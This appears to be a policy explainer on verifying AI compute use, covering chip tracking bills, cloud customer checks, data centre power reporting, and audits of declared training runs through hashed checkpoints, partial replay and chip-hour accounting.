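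The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. It is close to passing. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

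Much will depend on which method Commerce chooses. A company's statement about its own chips is self-declared data, and Megaspeed would presumably have signed one. Inspections and location signals are stronger evidence, and they work well together. The signals cover every chip all the time but can be tampered with, so an inspector can check a few hundred chips thoroughly to see whether the signals are accurate.

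### Checks on customers

Even a perfect record of where chips are would not have covered everything that worried the US government about Megaspeed, because Alibaba could use chips in Malaysia without moving them. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power. To find out who uses a chip, a government has to rely on the company that rents it out.

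Several proposals would require cloud providers to check customers as banks do, verifying a customer's identity, owners and stated purpose before renting out large numbers of chips. The US executive order of 2023 was meant to introduce identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates customer checks as "near-term", meaning they need some engineering but no new research. It rates the use of cloud companies' billing records as deployable today, because providers already record which chips each customer uses and for how long.

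The main weakness is that a customer can split its order among providers. Reaching New York's threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on the H100 chips in the earlier examples. The same paper describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which each provider would add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold. If the warning came at half the threshold, a customer using one provider would trigger it after about 35 million chip-hours, but a customer that divided the work equally among four would use about 17 million at each and not trigger it.

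Providers could close that gap by reporting large customers to a shared registry under a common code, such as the Legal Entity Identifier. A customer could still avoid detection by renting through several shell companies, unless the provider also found out who owned them. The registry would not cover customers who buy their own chips.

Checks on buyers are therefore as important as checks on renters, and the alleged smuggling cases suggest that fairly simple ones would help. Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath Online, and its reported imports were worth about 800 times that. The mismatch was a reason to ask who was paying, although it could have an innocent explanation, since companies often borrow to buy equipment and Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money. Nvidia named Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days after the company's ownership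 changed.

Before accepting an order, a seller could also estimate how much power the chips would need and compare it with the data centre capacity available to the buyer. OBON, a Bangkok firm, reportedly received servers worth at least $2.5 billion in a case that led to charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Grunewald calculates that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in total. Tom's Hardware describes a similar gap between Megaspeed's declared capacity and its imports. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so 136,000 H100s would need about 190 megawatts.

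In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, to stop companies from using remote access to get round export controls. A registry would support this licensing, because an official deciding on a new order could check whether the buyer's earlier chips were where they should be.

### Data centres that report their power use

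Governments already collect some information about data centres, mostly for environmental reasons. The EU's 2023 energy efficiency law covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for several hundred H100s. Each year, operators must report their energy and water use, waste heat, share of renewable power, and server and storage capacity to a European database. The first reports were due in September 2024. The public part of the database contains only totals, and the reporting form has no field for the number of AI chips at a site.

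The EU duty is therefore a weak substitute for a chip registry, but it produces a list of buildings and their power capacity, which inspectors could compare with chip records. Electricity companies could show how many sites should be on that list, because they know which customers draw enough power to be covered, whether or not those customers have filed.

The United States has no federal duty of this kind. A 2024 Senate bill would have set up a voluntary reporting system, with no power threshold and no penalties, but Congress didn't pass it. The *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, which Representative Don Beyer introduced on 8 June with Nanette Barragán, would make annual reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compulsory for AI facilities above 50 megawatts. Connected groups of facilities would count together. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán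 Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) sets out the terms:

- The EPA would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information.
- It would first ask an operator that missed a deadline to correct the problem.
- If no report arrived within six months of the due date, it could impose a penalty based on the facility's size and the length of the delay.
- The bill sets no dollar amount and authorises no extra money for the agency.

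The last point is a serious weakness, because an agency without staff to look for missing reports will rarely find any. The bill also lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the House, where Barragán sits on one of the two committees responsible for the bill.

For AI oversight, 50 megawatts is a fairly high threshold. A site just below it could run about 36,000 H100s, which would take roughly 80 days to perform 10^26 operations. Newer chips would finish sooner on the same power. A developer could therefore train a frontier model, as New York defines it, at a site below the reporting threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of these sites but also many that do nothing unusual. The rule that counts connected facilities together should help, if "connected" includes sites that share a training run over a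 long-distance network.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as good enough today to detect large computing sites, but notes that it can't by itself distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. The paper found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

### Cost, security and customers' privacy

Registering a chip should cost little, though chip companies and their resellers complain about the cost. The GB300s in the Malaysian trade records were worth about $45,000 each. If registering and inspecting a chip cost $100 over its lifetime, that would add about 0.2% to the price.

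Delay is a more serious expense. A $45,000 chip with a useful life of five years loses about $25 of value a day, so a month's wait for paperwork costs around $740 per chip, or about $13 million for an order of that size. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". But he would gladly adopt Nvidia's location software if it helped his customers get approval. A registry could also reduce the delay by giving quick approval to buyers whose earlier chips were all accounted for.

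Spies and saboteurs would value a list of every large group of AI chips, so exact addresses belong in a restricted tier. Any new function in a chip could also give hackers a way in, though that risk depends heavily on what the function does. A chip that only signs a reply to a location request gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that obeys a remote order to shut down, as the "pause button" plan might require. Foreign buyers may distrust both kinds of chip, and some would buy from a supplier that doesn't track its chips, so the registry would miss those chips.

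Customer privacy is a stronger objection to checks by cloud providers than to a chip registry. A registry can record a chip's owner and location without recording who rents it or what they use it for. Location signals can also be less intrusive than inspections, since they don't require anyone to enter the building and could reveal only the chip's general area. But a provider that checks its customers has to collect their owners' names and the purpose of their work, and a start-up might not want either to reach a rival or a foreign government.

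Egan and Heim's proposal limits the intrusion on customers' privacy by counting chip-hours without looking at data or code. Lawmakers could limit it further by having providers keep the records and report only customers above a high threshold. Most customers are small, so they would never appear in a government file.

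## Checking declared training runs

A registry of chips can show who was able to carry out a large training run, but not what the chips were doing. The finished model isn't enough to establish how much compute its training used either. Suppose two developers each train a model with 400 billion parameters, one on 4 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, the first run took 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold, and the second took 3.6 × 10^25, well over it. The two files of weights are the same size, and neither contains a record of how long training lasted.

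The second developer could prove the size of its run by handing over its training data, its code and the versions of the model it saved during training, but these are the things it most wants to keep from rivals. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an alternative that most later work builds on. The developer keeps a detailed record of the run, and an inspector checks the record by repeating small parts of the run under conditions that keep the contents secret.

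### A record the developer can't rewrite

The record contains the settings, the training data in the order the model saw it, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The developer keeps the record on its own computers and submits only hashes to the registry. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash.

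With some refinements from later work, the procedure would run like this:

1. Before training, the developer files hashes of its code, settings and data order. It also files the seed, a short number that generates the model's random starting weights.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and files the hash of each.
3. At the end, it seals the record with a final hash that depends on all the earlier ones.
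4. Only then does the inspector choose at random which parts to test.

If the developer knew in advance which parts the inspector would choose, it could prepare honest records for those parts alone. Sealing prevents later edits, but a developer can also seal a false record (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *ReplayAudit*). Shavit would therefore tie the record to the hardware. Software built into each chip would hash the weights in the chip's memory at random moments, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explained every hash an inspector found.

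Reinforcement learning complicates the first step because much of the training data doesn't exist until the model generates it. Shavit had no clear answer in 2023, and developers have since devoted more of their computing to reinforcement learning. They could file hashes of the data as the model produces it, but that would give them more chances to tamper during training.

### Repeating small parts of the run

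To test one interval, the inspector loads a checkpoint, trains it on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. An honest developer can fail an exact comparison because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer kept three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would give 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but adding the two 0.4s first would give 101. AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently. Shavit proposed accepting any result close enough to the filed checkpoint, but a dishonest developer could then file a slightly altered checkpoint and still pass.

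The company Gensyn has since shown that the match can be exact. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.61 billion parameters that Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for 29.5 days. The software does every sum in a fixed order, so anyone can repeat a step on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get identical numbers. This made training about five times as expensive as with standard software, or nearly seven times counting the hashing of the model at every step. The run took about 3.9 × 10^21 operations, roughly one 26,000th of New York's threshold.

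Xia and colleagues worked with larger models but shorter runs. They reproduced 2,100 steps of fine-tuning exactly, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their checks caught false reports and skipped updates that they had planted. As with missing chips, a small random sample can easily miss small-scale cheating. If one step of a 200-step run has been altered, an inspector who checks 10 steps at random has a 5% chance of picking it. Concentrating on steps with unusual readings cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the planted fault was a changed learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), but increased it by 38% where the fault was skipped updates. The team also knew which steps it had altered when it decided how many to check, and an inspector wouldn't have that information.

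A developer trying to stay under a compute threshold would probably leave out part of the run rather than alter single steps. Suppose it trained on 15 trillion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 10 billion, which makes 1,500 intervals. It omits 1,100 checkpoints from the middle and declares the 400 intervals that remain as a complete run of 4 trillion tokens. Every declared interval is genuine except the one that spans the cut. An inspector who reruns 20 of the 400 intervals, chosen at random, has a 5% chance of including that one.

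*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), recommends running tests that take little compute on every interval to catch this kind of splice. In the example, the weights would change far more in the interval containing the splice than in any other. Developers also have to file the seed, because they could otherwise hide the early part of a run by presenting a half-trained model as the random starting point.

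### Compute accounting and the missing 8%

These checks can show that a declared run took place as described, but a developer might have carried out a second run and not declared it. Compute accounting looks for the computing such a run would have used. The inspector works out how many chip-hours the declared work needed and compares that with the hours available:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (a chip's top speed per hour × the share of it achieved)

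For example, a cluster of 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. At 40% of top speed, an H100 does about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. If the developer declares training runs and customer services that add up to 2.86 × 10^26 operations, the declared work would take 199 million chip-hours, or 92% of the total. The other 8% is 17 million chip-hours, enough for 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which is two and a half times the EU's threshold and a quarter of New York's.

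The inspector now has to explain the gap. The shares below are invented, but the categories are ordinary ones.

| Explanation | Share of capacity | Chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips idle or under repair | 4% | 8.6 million | Power readings and repair records |
| Work repeated after crashes | 2% | 4.3 million | Logs and saved checkpoints |
| Experiments too small to declare | 1% | 2.2 million | Job records, with a few experiments repeated |
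| Unexplained | 1% | 2.2 million | None |

The unexplained 1% could have supplied about 3.1 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold. But if the same amount went unexplained every quarter, the total would reach 1.2 × 10^25 in a year, which is above the threshold, so the inspector should carry the unexplained amount forward each quarter.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that chips run at 40% of their top speed. An honest developer that kept every chip busy all quarter, but reached only 36.8% of top speed, would also appear to have 8% of its chip-hours missing. A developer that secretly reached 44% would have finished the declared work in 181 million chip-hours, leaving 16% of its capacity free. To keep developers from gaining hidden time through faster code, Baker and colleagues would have the inspector assume a high efficiency and help slower developers reach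 it. They note that chips can run at below 1% to around 90% of their top speed, depending on the job.

A cheat could also fill the gap with invented work, either by declaring the same job twice or by adding to its code calculations that it never ran. Baker and colleagues consider the added calculations harder to detect than the duplicate jobs.

Sensors can help check a declared training run without relying on the developer's own figures. Chips draw power in different patterns when they train a model than when they serve customers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether these patterns can be used to check declarations on Nvidia H200 chips, including cases where training is hidden inside work declared as serving. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system, which has not yet been built, for recording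 fingerprints of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster.

### What is ready

Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews to identify six largely independent ways of verifying how states use AI chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Any one of the six could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a state that cheated would have to evade several at once.

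They conclude that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, but that determined states could probably get round the technical layers until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart similarly estimated in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, still places proof of training and chips that count their own operations at the research stage.

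The Gensyn run and the fine-tuning tests came after that survey, so re-running has moved on since. The other steps have changed less.

| Step | What people have tried on real systems | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Filing hashes of a run | A full training run of a small model, hashed at every step | A common format and an authority to hold the hashes |
| Repeating parts of it | The same small model, and fine-tuning of models up to 14 billion parameters | Tests at frontier scale, with secret data and reinforcement learning |
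| Adding up chip-hours | Cloud companies' ordinary billing | Reliable estimates of efficiency |
| Measuring power or current | Experiments on individual types of chip | Trials in a working data centre whose operator tries to cheat |
| Proof from inside the chip | Confidential safety tests of AI models | Chips that can resist a government's engineers |

A technically ready method may also face legal, commercial or sovereignty objections. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), another survey of these methods, deliberately leaves those objections out, so a method could do well in that survey and still be unacceptable to every government that would have to use it.

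### What a domestic regulator could do now

A domestic regulator can do without much of this technology, because it can demand documents and punish people who falsify them. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 8 × 10^24 operations. On H100s at 40% of peak speed, that takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. If the developer's cloud company billed it for 9 million over the same weeks, the regulator could ask what the other 3.4 million were for. The developer may have used them for experiments or for serving customers, but it should have records of that too.

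Financial audits can help for the same reason. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s costs about $140 million, which is hard to hide from an auditor. Baker and colleagues rate audits as a supporting check because a company can forge its documents, though forgery is riskier when staff have a way to report it.

A large run also involves many people. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewarding whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper is about enforcing an international ban on some AI research, but several of its 28 methods would suit an ordinary regulator. One is to have at least five employees from different divisions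 sign a statement that the company is complying. Another is to station inspectors permanently at the company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

These methods work less well if only a few loyal employees know the true size of a run. AI companies already limit access to their most valuable projects for security reasons, and as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will be able to notice a false declaration.

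### What rival states would need

Between rival states, the government that would normally punish a false declaration may be the one making it. It could order a cloud company to alter its bills, and it could imprison anyone who talked. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a wide range of employees to regularly visit a building that the other side controls, so that a whistleblower's visit wouldn't stand out. That might work, but only an unusually cooperative government would agree to it.

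Inspectors would also need somewhere to repeat parts of a run. Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides have examined and that is cut off from the outside world, but nobody has yet built one that two rival governments trust. The developer would bring its real data and checkpoints, both sides would confirm that they matched the filed hashes, and only the verdict would leave the site.

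*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor to monitor it. The monitoring processors in a cluster could jointly certify that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

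### Would it cost too much or reveal too much?

Much of Gensyn's fivefold overhead comes from making different kinds of hardware produce exactly the same results. No frontier developer would accept that overhead, and neither would a government worried about falling behind. But an inspector who re-runs the training on the same type of chip as the developer can avoid much of it, because the software only has to give the same result each time on that chip, which is easier to achieve. The drawback is that the inspector has to trust the chip, and Chinese officials might not trust one designed in America.

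The other costs look manageable. The 3.6 × 10^25 run needs about 25 million chip-hours, or $50 million at $2 an hour. Each checkpoint is nearly 5 terabytes, because the developer has to save the weights and two more numbers for each parameter. Storing 1,500 checkpoints for a year at $20 per terabyte a month would cost about $1.7 million, and repeating 2% of the run would cost about $1 million. Together these are a little over 5% of the training cost. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, so 5% might be tolerable. This estimate leaves out the cost of building a trusted cluster.

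Checking a run while keeping its details secret is harder, and the successful demonstrations didn't attempt it. Gensyn published its data and code, and Xia and colleagues let the auditor see everything. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that repeats parts of a run inside secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a processor that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. But Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, would avoid the need to trust hardware. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that such proofs are harder for training than for running a finished model, because they have to cover every adjustment to the weights as well as the model's answers.

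An inspector may not need to see any secrets if the question is narrow enough. To enforce a compute threshold, it is often sufficient to show that a developer had too few chip-hours for a larger run, which requires meter readings and bills but not model weights. Scher and Thiergart describe an even simpler method for data centres that only serve customers. It limits the data that can pass between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group can still answer questions in text but can't efficiently join a large training run. An inspector would have to examine the cables but wouldn't need to see any code. Developers are getting better at training over slow connections, so the limit would have to tighten over time, and the method wouldn't work at a site where the developer openly trains its models.
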